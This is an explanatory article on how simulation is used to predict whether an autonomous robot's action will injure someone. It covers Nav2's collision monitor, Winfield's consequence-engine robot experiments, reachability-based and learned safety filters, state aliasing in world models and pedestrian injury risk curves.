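# Using simulation to predict whether an autonomous system's action will injure someone, and what simulation misses

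## What it means to test an action in a simulation

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a delivery robot, driverless car or software agent, that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Some of these actions can hurt people. Engineers try to catch such actions in advance with simulation, a step-by-step calculation of how a situation will develop from a given starting state. The program that runs the calculation is called a simulator, and it contains rules for objects, people and sensors. Engineers describe the scene to the simulator, add the action the system is about to take, and check whether anyone is injured in the result.

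Suppose a wheeled robot in a warehouse is rolling at 0.8 metres per second towards a person standing one metre in front of its bumper. The robot runs Nav2, an open-source navigation package for ROS, the Robot Operating System. A filter sits between the steering program and the motors. According to ROS's *Nav2 Collision Monitor*, the filter either passes a speed command through, scales it down or replaces it with a stop.

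In one of its modes, the filter simulates the robot's next two seconds of motion. It moves a copy of the robot's outline ahead by a tenth of a second's travel, here 8 centimetres, and counts how many of the latest sensor points fall inside it. Then it repeats the step. After the thirteenth move, the outline has travelled 1.04 metres and the person's shins are inside it, so the collision is about 1.3 seconds away. The default margin in Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* is two seconds, so the filter slows the robot to about 0.5 metres per second so that the remaining metre takes two seconds to cover. The calculation takes about 5 milliseconds with a laser scanner that returns 360 points.

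Nav2 does not offer this check as a certified safety device. The check is about as simple as it can be, but more elaborate ones run the same kind of loop.

### The simulation loop

*The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, by Davis and Marcus, gives the general procedure in a few lines of pseudocode. The program starts with a detailed description of the scene at one moment. It applies the rules of the domain to work out an equally detailed description of the scene a short time later, adds that to a list, and repeats the process from the new description. It stops when some condition is met, and the list is its prediction.

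Their example is a ball falling to the ground. Two numbers describe the ball at time t: its height x(t) and its velocity v(t), both measured upward. With a time step Δ and the acceleration of gravity g, the rule for the height is:

x(t+Δ) = x(t) + Δ·v(t)

and the rule for the velocity is:

v(t+Δ) = v(t) − Δ·g

The program stops when x is zero or less, because the ball has then reached the ground. For a drop from 1 metre, with Δ = 0.1 s and g = 9.8 m/s², the loop gives these values:

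| Time (s) | Height (m) | Velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | −0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.902 | −1.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.706 | −2.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.412 | −3.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | −4.90 |
| 0.6 | −0.470 | −5.88 |

A real ball lands after √(2/9.8) ≈ 0.45 s, moving at 4.4 m/s. The simulated ball is still 2 centimetres above the floor at 0.5 s. When the loop stops, it is 47 centimetres below the floor and moving about a third faster than the real ball does when it lands.

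The error comes from the time step, since the law of gravity in those two lines is correct. For each tenth of a second, the program uses the ball's speed at the beginning of that tenth, when it was slower, so the simulated ball lags behind the real one (in the first step it does not move at all). The lag in height is g·t·Δ/2, or 24.5 centimetres at half a second. A step ten times shorter makes the lag ten times smaller. With Δ = 0.01 s, the loop stops at 0.46 s with the ball moving at 4.5 m/s, but it takes 46 rounds of calculation instead of six.

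A simulation can also miss an event if its time step is too long. Davis and Marcus imagine holding one compact disc flat in the air and dropping another onto it from a metre above. The falling disc arrives at about 4.5 m/s. If the step is longer than about a third of a millisecond, the disc can be above the other at one step and below it at the next, so the program never registers a collision. The warehouse robot's filter also needs a short step because, according to ROS's *Function nav2_collision_monitor::projectState*, it moves the simulated robot in a straight line during each step and changes its heading by the angle turned in that time. A robot turning at one radian per second changes its heading by almost 6 degrees in a tenth of a second.

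A simulator can learn its rules from data instead of using equations that somebody wrote down. Such a simulator is called a world model, and it predicts what follows a given action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a common design, in which the model compresses camera images and other readings into a compact internal state, predicts the next state from the current one and a proposed action, and then repeats the prediction from the new state. Many of these models draw each next state at random from a range of likely ones, so several runs from the same start give several possible futures. Oh also warns that researchers use the term "world model" inconsistently, and that some apply it to any internal representation that helps a system predict.

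### The parts of a harm check

Running the simulation loop produces a list of states. Deciding from that list whether to act requires additional components, and the warehouse robot has a simple version of each.

| Part | In the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The robot's outline, its speed, and the points that its sensors have just measured |
| Rules of motion | A straight line for each tenth of a second, then a turn |
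| Model of other people | Measured points that stay where they are |
| Candidate action | The speed command that the steering program has just issued |
| Test for harm | Four or more points inside the outline within two seconds |
| Rule for the answer | Slow down until the collision is at least two seconds away |

The third row is the weakest. The loop in Nav2's *polygon.cpp* (2022) moves the robot at every step but keeps the measured points fixed, so it treats a person as a stationary object. Suppose a person three metres away is walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s. The two will meet in less than 1.4 seconds. In the simulation, the robot covers 1.6 metres in two seconds and stops well short of where the person started, so the function returns the value labelled "There is no collision".

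The filter repeats the calculation as new readings arrive, so it can still detect the collision later. When the gap has shrunk to about 1.6 metres, the simulated outline reaches the person, and the calculation gives two seconds until contact. But the robot and the person are closing at 2.2 m/s, which leaves only about 0.7 seconds. Whether the robot can stop in that time depends on its brakes.

The test for harm is also crude because it detects only contact, so a brush against a trouser leg counts the same as a blow that breaks a shin. Some designs separate this test from the physics simulation so that engineers can change one without changing the other. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) describes a robot architecture in which one module predicts where everybody will go, a second labels the outcome safe or dangerous, a third weighs that label against the robot's task,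 and a fourth picks the action.

### Checking during operation and testing before release

The warehouse filter is a run-time check, meaning a simulation that runs during operation and can block or change an action before it takes effect. Engineers much more commonly use simulators for pre-release testing, in which they simulate many situations before putting a system into use. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* names Gazebo and Webots among the standard programs for this and explains that developing a robot's controller in a simulator first saves time and lowers the risk from bugs.

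Run-time checks and pre-release testing use the same loop, but they evaluate different things. A run-time check evaluates one action in the robot's actual situation. It has to work from whatever the sensors picked up and finish before the action is due, which in the warehouse means within milliseconds. Pre-release testing can take hours or weeks. It evaluates the system's behaviour across a set of invented situations, and engineers can respond to a bad result by redesigning the system.

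Davis and Marcus argue that simulation works best when the task is prediction, information is complete, there is a reasonably good theory of the domain, and the scales of time and space are not extreme. The need for complete information causes a different problem for each use. A robot in a corridor seldom has complete information, because half of the person may be behind a door. An engineer testing before release has complete information about the simulated corridor, because the engineer wrote it, but can't be sure that the real corridor will resemble it.

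### Missed harms and false alarms

Any simulation test can miss a harm by passing a harmful action as safe, or raise a false alarm by predicting harm from a harmless action.

The warehouse filter's settings involve a tradeoff between missing real obstacles and detecting false ones. By default, the filter counts something as an obstacle only if it returns at least four sensor readings inside the outline. A walking stick may return only three, in which case the robot will drive into it. With a threshold of one, the filter detects the stick but also counts every speck of dust that reflects the laser. For sensors that measure in three dimensions, the filter also has a height band, which by default keeps only points between 5 and 50 centimetres above the ground. This removes the floor and the ceiling lights, but also the head of a person bending over a low shelf.

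Suppose a check tests 1,000 candidate actions, 10 of which would hurt someone. It flags 8 of the harmful actions and raises 50 false alarms on harmless ones. It passes the other 942 actions, including the 2 harmful ones it missed. Its recall, the share of harmful actions it detects, is 80 per cent. Blocking all 1,000 actions would raise recall to 100 per cent but would also prevent the robot from moving.

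In practice, nobody has this table. When a run-time check blocks an action, engineers can't tell from the robot's log whether the action would have hurt anyone. They learn that the check missed a harmful action when someone is injured. To measure the check's recall, they have to find harmful cases some other way, such as by staging collisions with dummies.

### Craik, Dennett and Asimov

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the nervous system is a calculating machine that can model outside events, which lets an animal anticipate them. One that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head and react to dangers before they arise.

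Craik's account of how this works resembles the simulation loop. In the passages that Farnam Street's *The Nature of Explanation* reprints, reasoning has three stages: a person translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into actions or expectations. Craik's favourite machine was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies to give the water level at a port. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but Craik argued that a model need not look like its object as long as it works the same way "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". Computer animation can resemble its object closely and still predict badly. A model that works well for one aspect may also leave out others. The tide predictor is an excellent model of water level, but it can't predict an oil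 slick because nothing in it represents oil.

Half a century later the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the same idea to classify creatures by how they find out which actions are bad. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built robots based on this idea, summarizes the classification in *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014). Darwinian creatures cannot adapt as individuals, so the testing happens through natural selection. Skinnerian creatures learn by trying actions out, which works as long as the trial does not kill them. Popperian creatures try actions out internally first and discard the bad ones. The Skinnerian method has a further drawback for a robot among people, since the one harmed by a bad trial is often a bystander.

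SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* traces Isaac Asimov's First Law to a story of May 1941. Its first clause is "A robot may not injure a human being". Because this rule concerns outcomes, a robot can obey it only if it can tell, before it moves, which movements will injure someone. Asimov's fictional robots therefore have to be Popperian, meaning that they test actions in an internal model before taking them. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, reviewed the stories and found that even these robots could seldom act without some risk to a human. In the first story, the robot Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, having judged that to be the lesser harm. Clarke adds that the probabilities behind such judgements are estimates.

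In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn the law into something a planning program could follow. Their program checks every listed effect of an action against a set of conditions it must not disturb, such as "never delete a file that has no backup", and rejects or repairs any plan that would break one. To make this tractable, they assumed that the program has complete and correct information, that nothing else in the world causes change, and that every action has fully predictable effects. They also required each action's description to list everything the action alters. They acknowledged that these assumptions are strong. The requirement to list every effect matters most for injury, because the program can accept a harmful plan if the harmful effect is not listed.

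### When "no harm predicted" is evidence

A simulation can show only the events its model can produce. In the imaginary thousand actions, one in a hundred was harmful before the check and about one in 470 among those that passed, so passing was evidence of safety. Now suppose that all ten harmful actions involve the robot spilling hot soup from a tray, and that the simulator has no liquids. The check flags the same 50 harmless actions as before but passes all ten harmful ones. About one in 95 of the 950 actions that pass will scald somebody, which is no improvement on the original rate. A pass looks the same in both cases, because the program ran and nobody in the simulation was hurt. The difficulty for anyone who builds or judges such a check is working out when a simulation that predicts no harm is evidence that none will occur.

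## Robots that simulate each action before taking it

The warehouse robot's filter tests only the command that the steering program has already issued, and it treats people as stationary. In the 2010s, Alan Winfield and his colleagues built small robots that instead simulate the actions open to them, along with the movements of everyone nearby, twice a second and discard the actions that end badly. Winfield calls the component that does this a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot without it. Winfield stresses on Robohub that the engine only rules actions out.

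### Inside the consequence engine

Blum, Winfield and Hafner's *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* describes the design through an experiment with six small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One has to drive the length of a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide, at no more than 10 centimetres per second. The other five stand in for pedestrians looking at their phones. They start at random places, drive straight ahead, and turn only when their infrared sensors detect something a few centimetres away.

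The first module, a tracker, uses motion-capture cameras above the arena to follow reflective markers on the robots. It broadcasts every robot's position and heading 15 times a second, and the simulation starts from these readings.

The internal simulator is a program called Stage, which runs on a laptop and contains a copy of the corridor and the robots. The simulated robots run the same control code as the real ones, so a simulated pedestrian turns away from walls and other pedestrians much as a real one does. The engine can therefore predict that one pedestrian will swerve to avoid another and end up in the robot's way. Stage runs about 600 times faster than real time. The engine starts a new round of simulations every half second, so each round can cover 300 simulated seconds, enough to test 30 actions for 10 seconds each.

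The corridor robot has 18 candidate actions, each a drive to a different point on a 6-by-3 grid with the usual infrared avoidance switched on. To save computing time, the engine ignores grid points and other robots outside a limited area around the robot, so it runs only about ten simulations per update.

The action evaluator then checks each predicted path and labels the action dangerous if the robot comes within 0.22 metres of another robot at any moment. A pass at 0.21 metres gets the same label as a head-on collision, and closeness to walls doesn't affect the label.

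The safety logic scores each action using this label and the robot's task. Every grid point has a base value, which rises towards the far end of the corridor and falls towards the walls. For a dangerous action, the safety logic typically subtracts 100 times the highest base value on the grid. Suppose the point nearest the goal has the highest value, 10, and a point just ahead of the robot has a value of 3. If another robot is about to cross the path to the far point, the score for moving there drops to 10 − 1,000 = −990. The last module, action selection, picks the action with the highest score, which in this case is moving to the point just ahead.

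Every dangerous action loses the same amount, so when all 18 actions are dangerous, the penalty doesn't change their ranking. The action with the best base value then scores highest, even if another would lead to a much gentler encounter.

The design also needs a horizon, meaning how far ahead each simulation runs. A short horizon leaves no time to get out of the way. With a very long one, every action looks dangerous because somebody will come close eventually, and the robot has no safe action left. The experimenters let the horizon vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds for each action. When a simulation ends safely, the engine lengthens that action's horizon by half for the next update. When it ends in danger, the engine shortens the horizon by a fifth and immediately runs the simulation again.

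Shortening the simulation can make a dangerous action appear safe. If a 12-second simulation predicts a close pass after 10 seconds, the repeat covers only 9.6 seconds and misses it. The engine may well detect the danger in a later update, but until then it treats the action as safe.

### What the corridor experiment measured

For comparison, the experimenters also had the same robot drive straight at the goal using only its infrared sensors. They ran both versions from matching starting positions, 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation. The robot with the engine took about 50 per cent longer and travelled about 30 per cent further. A straight run covers 2 metres in 20 seconds, so the robot with the engine travelled roughly 2.6 metres in 30 seconds.

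Safety was measured as the share of the run that the robot spent with another robot inside the 0.22-metre limit. This measure doesn't count collisions, which infrared avoidance prevented even without the engine. The experiment therefore shows that the engine helped the robot keep its distance, but it can't show that this prevented any injuries.

By this measure, the robot with the engine was almost perfectly safe in simulation. The improvement with real robots was large but less complete. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, writes that the likelihood of a pedestrian robot entering the safety zone "falls to zero", which fits the simulated runs better than the real ones. The simulated runs had an advantage because the same simulator predicted the pedestrians' movements and produced them. Robots also got stuck on walls or each other in 10 to 20 per cent of the simulated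 runs because of how the experimenters had calibrated the virtual sensors, and the statistics exclude those runs.

The result also depends on the safety distance. In preliminary tests, the robot could maintain a distance of at most about 0.2 metres in this corridor with this many pedestrians. If it had to keep half a metre from everyone, its safety zone would fill the width of the corridor, and it could not get through however many actions it simulated.

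None of the five pedestrians had a consequence engine. Winfield also sent two robots with engines towards each other, each simulating the other as moving in a straight line. They passed without difficulty in four of five runs. In the other run, they turned into each other's path and kept blocking each other, as people sometimes do on a pavement, before getting past. Assuming that pedestrians will ignore the robot works for people on their phones, but it gives wrong predictions about someone who is trying to get out of the robot's way.

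### A robot that may bump into a person

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, had already used a consequence engine for a harder problem, in which the robot can prevent an injury only by risking a smaller one. A robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The action evaluator gives each predicted outcome a danger score of 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. With four possible actions, the scores are:

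| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the lowest danger score for the person. Here the scores differ, and going right has the lowest, at 4, so the robot drives into her path and accepts a collision to keep her out of the hole. A rule against all contact would have left the robot standing still while she fell. Winfield and colleagues picked the scores by hand, without data on how badly such a collision would hurt anyone.

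Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-puck robots and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. In the first trial, the robot was alone and the hole lay on the direct route to its goal. The robot went round the hole in every run. The second trial added another robot to play the role of the person. This robot could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. The first robot left its route and intercepted the other in every run. The researchers don't give the number of runs for either trial.

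The interception worked because the second robot had its own infrared avoidance. When the rescuer came close, the second robot turned away from it and so away from the hole. The method relies on a person reacting the same way, but someone looking at a phone might walk into the robot and then carry on towards the hole.

The third trial had two robots in the role of people, both starting at the same distance from the hole and heading for it. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the counts for 33 runs:

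| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One rescued | 16 | 48% |
| Both rescued | 3 | 9% |
| Neither rescued | 14 | 42% |

In the 14 failures, the robot had enough time to rescue one of the two. In videos of the runs, the robot starts towards one, turns towards the other and reaches neither, which Winfield calls dithering.

### Why the robot dithered

Every half second the engine starts again from the latest positions and keeps nothing from the previous round. In the e-puck version, each action's score includes a strong bonus for moving towards anyone whose simulated path ends in the hole. When two people are equally far from the hole, their bonuses are almost equal, so a small difference in measured position can decide which rescue scores higher and which person the robot turns towards. By the next update the positions have shifted slightly, and if the other rescue now scores higher,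 the robot turns back.

The robot loses time whenever it changes direction. In one run that Winfield and colleagues show, the engine had predicted danger for both people by 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds the robot had missed its chance. At top speed on a single course, it could have covered 48 centimetres in that interval. Noise contributed a good deal to the successful runs. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected one person's danger an update before the other's, and the robot was already on its way when the engine detected the second danger.

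Winfield and colleagues had left out any rule for choosing between the two people, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. But even an arbitrary rule, such as finishing the first rescue before considering another, would have removed the oscillation. However, a robot that always finished its first rescue would also continue one that had become hopeless.

A weaker remedy is to require a clear difference in score before the robot changes its action. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used one in a version for NAO robots, which are small humanoids. Their engine runs about once a second and enforces the best action only if its score beats the next best by at least 0.2. It rates the person's safety between 0 and 1 with the formula

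safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the predicted final distance in metres between the person and the danger. A person who ends up half a metre away scores 0.92, and one who walks right up to the danger scores 0.08. With one person at risk, the robot intervened reliably, even when it had to disobey an order to do so.

Winfield later reported that the same code still changed targets in three of five trials when two people were at risk, and he called the robot "pathologically indecisive". Near the middle of the curve, an 8-centimetre shift in the predicted distance changes the score by about 0.2, so an ordinary revision of the forecast can exceed the margin.

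### What the experimenters supplied

These robots worked in a world that their builders had simplified. The motion-capture system gave the tracker almost noiseless positions for every robot, including those hidden behind others, which an onboard camera could not have seen. The hole was virtual, and the experimenters entered its location in advance. They also built the map of the arena into the simulator, so the engine could not respond to a change in the surroundings. In the corridor, the simulator contained the actual control program of the robots acting as pedestrians, and no such program exists for people.

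Low speed made the short horizon workable. At 10 centimetres per second, a robot travels about a metre in the 10 seconds it simulates. If a robot moving at 1 metre per second and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second approached each other, they would close a gap of 24 metres in the same time. The robot would have to track people at that distance, often round corners, and accurately predict where each person was going for the full 10 seconds.

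A real robot can switch actions during the 10 seconds. With 18 choices every half second, there are 18²⁰ possible sequences, or about 10²⁵, while the laptop had time for about 30 simulations. The engine therefore assumes that the robot will keep to one action for the full 10 seconds. This can cause false alarms, because the engine may reject a route that would be safe if the robot turned aside halfway. It can also cause the engine to miss harms, because a route can be safe for 10 seconds and end somewhere with no safe way out.

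### Proving that the decision rule works

Experiments test only the situations that happen to arise. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, tried to prove properties of a consequence engine for every situation in a small artificial world. They rewrote the engine so that it could be checked by a model checker, a program that searches every possible execution of another program for one that breaks a stated rule.

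Dennis and colleagues also fixed a problem with the original rule. Suppose the hole doesn't endanger the person, but the robot would hit her if it went right. Her scores are then 0, 0, 4 and 0. The original rule, taken literally, keeps all three actions that don't harm her, including the one that drives the robot into the hole. Their version filters the actions first for the person's safety and then for the robot's, which removes that action too.

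The model checker needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot can move to any square in one step, and each of two people has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. They proved that the robot always reaches its goal, and that a person in danger never falls in if the robot has a safe path to her.

They could not prove that nobody ever falls into the hole, because person 2 sometimes does. A second analysis put the probability of falling at 0 for person 1 and 0.71875 for person 2. Before either person was in danger, the robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. This put the hole between the robot and person 2.

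Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and had the model checker try every combination of four bad outcomes for each, which makes 65,536 cases. In all of them, the engine chose an action that would put a person in the hole only if every other action would do the same.

This theorem is about predicted outcomes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop at the edge, the engine can choose to do nothing, satisfy the theorem and let her fall. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine can be no better than its simulator. They also note that each simulation covers a single action, so the engine can't recognise when an action that is harmless in itself leads to a position where every remaining option is harmful.

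### Computing the point of no return

Control engineers have a method for finding such positions, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, a 2026 paper on robot safety, sets out the standard version. Let s be the current state, and let f(s, a) be the state one step after action a. A function h(s) gives the safety margin, which is negative in any state that counts as a failure. The value V(s) is the lowest margin that will ever occur if the system does its best to avoid failure from now on. It satisfies the equation

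V(s) = min{ h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

The value V(s) is therefore the smaller of the current margin and the best value available at the next step. When V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if the current margin is large.

Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a stationary person, so its margin is the distance between them minus 0.5 metres. Once a second it can keep its speed or cut it by 1 metre per second, then travels at the chosen speed for one second. It is now 3.2 metres away and moving at 2 metres per second.

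| Action | Gap after 1 s | Speed after 1 s | Margin then | Value then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1.2 m | 2 m/s | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Brake | 2.2 m | 1 m/s | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A check that looks one second ahead passes both actions, because both leave a positive margin. But after keeping its speed, the robot can no longer avoid breaking the limit. Even with its hardest braking, it travels another metre, to within 20 centimetres of the person. The negative value shows this a second before the robot breaks the limit.

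Engineers use the calculation to build a safety filter, placed like the one in the warehouse robot. The filter does not change the planner's action while the robot is well inside the safe region. Near the boundary, it takes over and applies the action with the highest value. According to *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), such a filter works with any planner, including a neural network, and guarantees safety if its model of the robot and outside disturbances is accurate.

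### Safety filters in a learned state space

For a robot described by a few numbers, engineers can write down f and h and compute V in advance. Nobody knows how to write such equations for an arm pulling at a half-open bag of sweets when the only input is a camera image with thousands of pixels. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), from Andrea Bajcsy's research group, replaces both functions with learned ones.

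The first step is to train a world model on recordings of the robot, including some in which things go wrong. The model's encoder compresses camera images into a compact internal state, a list of numbers called the latent state. Another part of the model predicts the next latent state and replaces f. In *AnySafe* (2025), which builds on the method, the encoder also uses the previous latent state.

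Next, the researchers train a classifier to separate latent states that show a failure, such as spilled sweets, from those that don't. Its output replaces h, so they can use labelled examples of spills instead of a formula for one.

The third step is to estimate V inside the world model, without moving the real arm. The latent state has too many dimensions to make a table of every value, so researchers use reinforcement learning, which improves a program's choices through repeated trials. As *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explains, one network estimates the value of each action in each state, and training adjusts it until its estimates satisfy a slightly modified form of the equation for V. In the common actor-critic version, a second network learns to pick the safest action.

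In operation, the filter encodes the current image and estimates the value of the planner's proposed action. If the value is high enough, the arm carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the safest action it has learned. Most of the prediction happens during training, so the filter, unlike the consequence engine, doesn't have to simulate dozens of futures every half second.

The group tested the filter in simulation and on a Franka Research 3 robot arm. On the arm, they used it to prevent spills from a bag and to avoid toppling objects in a cluttered space. It worked both with a program that had learned the task by imitation and with a person steering the arm by remote control. Stage, the consequence engine's simulator, could not have predicted a spill because it does not represent a bag's contents.

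The hardware tests are good evidence that the method can handle hazards for which nobody has equations. But the method lacks the guarantee of classical reachability, which depends on a correct f and h, and the group describes its filter as an approximation. An error in the world model, the classifier or the estimated value could let a harmful action through. The method also needs examples of failure, which a laboratory can collect for spilled sweets but not for an arm crushing people's hands. A filter against injury would therefore have to learn from dummies or simulated accidents.

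The original filter detects only the kinds of failure it was trained on. *AnySafe* lets the user specify a new kind at run time by supplying an image of the situation to avoid. During training, the researchers pick images from the world model's data and treat each as a possible constraint. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* instead uses a model that handles both images and text to convert a person's spoken or written warning into a new set of forbidden states.

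### When the model drops the variable that safety needs

All these filters depend on what the encoder keeps. A latent state can't hold every detail the cameras record, and training determines which ones it keeps. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, distinguishes a state that is sufficient for a task from one that is sufficient for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something the system needs to know to choose a safe action.

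Suppose a robot earns a reward for every mug it hands to someone. Half of the mugs contain hot tea and half contain cold water. Temperature doesn't affect the reward, so an encoder trained to predict reward can give both mugs the same latent state without losing accuracy. If 2 per cent of the hot handovers scald somebody and none of the cold ones do, the best possible forecast from that shared state is a 1 per cent risk for every mug. This is correct on average, but if the robot's limit is 1.5 per cent, the check passes every handover, including the hot ones, whose actual risk exceeds the limit. A better classifier or planner would not help, because the encoder has discarded the temperature before either receives the state.

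Wang and colleagues call this state aliasing, and they identify several causes. The sensors may not register the difference, as when an ordinary camera films two closed mugs. The encoder may discard a difference that the sensors did register. Or the model may not retain an earlier observation, such as someone filling the mug from a kettle. More recordings of hot mugs will not stop the encoder from discarding temperature if the training objective still doesn't reward keeping it.

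Some world models learn to reconstruct the whole image instead of predicting only reward, but they can still lose a small hazard because it contributes little to the reconstruction error. A fingertip that covers 20 pixels makes up about 0.1 per cent of a 128-by-128-pixel image. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which predictable but irrelevant backgrounds took up the model's capacity and made it worse at its task. Those studies support the mechanism, but they measured task performance and don't show how often it leads to injury. The survey found no study that traced lost information to harm in a deployed robot.

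Average prediction error is therefore a poor test of a world model for safety. Wang and colleagues propose looking for decision-critical errors, which change a safety-relevant choice, such as which actions are acceptable or which one is safest. An error in the colour of a wall may affect thousands of pixels without changing any decision, but an error of a few centimetres in the position of a hand can reverse one. They also recommend probing the latent state directly, for example by training a small classifier to recover a known hazard from it. Engineers can do this before the robot serves anyone a drink. If the classifier can't distinguish hot mugs from cold ones better than chance, they have reason to suspect that the encoder has lost the information that distinguishes them.

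## Turning a simulated collision into a predicted injury

Even a model that tracks every hazard outputs only positions, speeds and forces, and someone has to work out from these whether a person is hurt. Winfield's engines used a distance limit, or danger scores that their builders picked by hand. Road-safety engineers use a simulator to find the car's speed when it hits a person. They then convert that speed into the probability of an injury of a given severity, using an injury risk function, which is a formula fitted to data on past injuries.

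Researchers usually score injury severity on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads* (Lübbe, Jeppsson and colleagues, 2024) describes the scale as running from 0 (no injury) to 6 (currently untreatable). *Exploration of Pedestrian Head Injuries—Collision Parameter Relationships* labels the levels between as minor (1), moderate (2), serious (3), severe (4) and critical (5). Someone with several injuries gets the score of the worst one, called the maximum AIS or MAIS. "MAIS 3+F" covers everyone whose worst injury is at least serious, plus all deaths.

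### A risk function for pedestrians

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted such functions to 202 American crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup truck hit a pedestrian. Both work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Their formula for the probability of injury is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a weighted sum of the impact speed in km/h, the height of the bonnet's front edge in centimetres, the pedestrian's sex (1 for male, 0 for female) and the pedestrian's age in years. Before multiplying, the user subtracts the sample average from each value. The averages are 42.79 km/h, 85.25 cm, 0.59 and 42.42 years.

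| Term in z | Moderate or worse | Serious or worse | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.686 | −0.460 | −3.280 |
| Speed | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.123 |
| Bonnet height | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.047 |
| Sex | 0.047 | −0.119 | 0.319 |
| Age | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| Speed × height | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

For an average pedestrian and an average vehicle, every term except the constant and the speed is zero. At 14 mph, or 22.5 km/h, z for a serious injury is −0.460 + 0.091 × (22.5 − 42.79) = −2.30, which gives a probability of 9.1 per cent. The same calculation at 6 mph gives 3.0 per cent.

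| Impact speed | Moderate or worse | Serious or worse | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mph (9.7 km/h) | 11% | 3.0% | 0.06% |
| 14 mph (22.5 km/h) | 27% | 9.1% | 0.3% |

A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 14 mph carries (14/6)² ≈ 5.4 times as much energy as the same car at 6 mph. The risk of serious injury only triples, so treating the energy ratio as an injury ratio overstates the difference in risk.

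A simulator that includes chance will give a range of impact speeds, and averaging those speeds before looking up the injury risk can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of the runs end in an impact at 10 km/h and half at 50 km/h. The risks of serious injury at those speeds are 3 and 55 per cent, which average 29 per cent. The risk at the average speed of 30 km/h is 16 per cent.

### How far to trust the curve

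Age makes a large difference to the risk of injury. By the formula, a 30-year-old hit at 14 mph has a 6.5 per cent risk of serious injury, while a 70-year-old has an 18 per cent risk. A 70-year-old hit at 6 mph has almost the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 14 mph. The AAA Foundation similarly found in crash data from the 1990s that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph had about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph.

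The size of the age effect is uncertain. Monfort and Mueller estimate that each year of age multiplies the odds of a serious injury by 1.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.06. Compounded over 40 years, the odds grow about threefold by the best estimate, 1.5-fold at the bottom of the interval and tenfold at the top. For the 70-year-old hit at 14 mph, that puts the risk between about 12 and 33 per cent, before counting the uncertainty in the other coefficients. Monfort and Mueller left out everyone aged 15 or younger, so the formula doesn't apply to children, who may be hit in the chest or head by a bonnet that would hit an adult's hip.

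The curve is also less reliable at low speeds. The middle half of the crashes happened at between 19 and 61 km/h, so fewer than a quarter were anywhere near 6 mph (about 10 km/h). At a speed of zero, the formula still gives a 5 per cent chance of a moderate injury, because an equation of this shape never reaches zero. This suggests that the figures for 6 mph are too high.

Crash databases overrepresent severe crashes because people seldom report collisions that hurt nobody. Monfort and Mueller corrected for this by weighting each crash using national statistics. After weighting, 39 crashes with minor injuries count as 93.6, and 27 with severe injuries count as 2.7, according to the journal version of their paper (attached to Glantz 2026, a public comment on a Californian study of vehicle weight). But the national statistics cover only crashes that the police recorded. For car occupants, Lübbe,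 Jeppsson and colleagues estimated how many injury-free crashes were missing from German data and added them. In crashes where a car hit the occupant's side of another car, the speed for a 10 per cent risk of serious injury then fell from 140 km/h to about half that.

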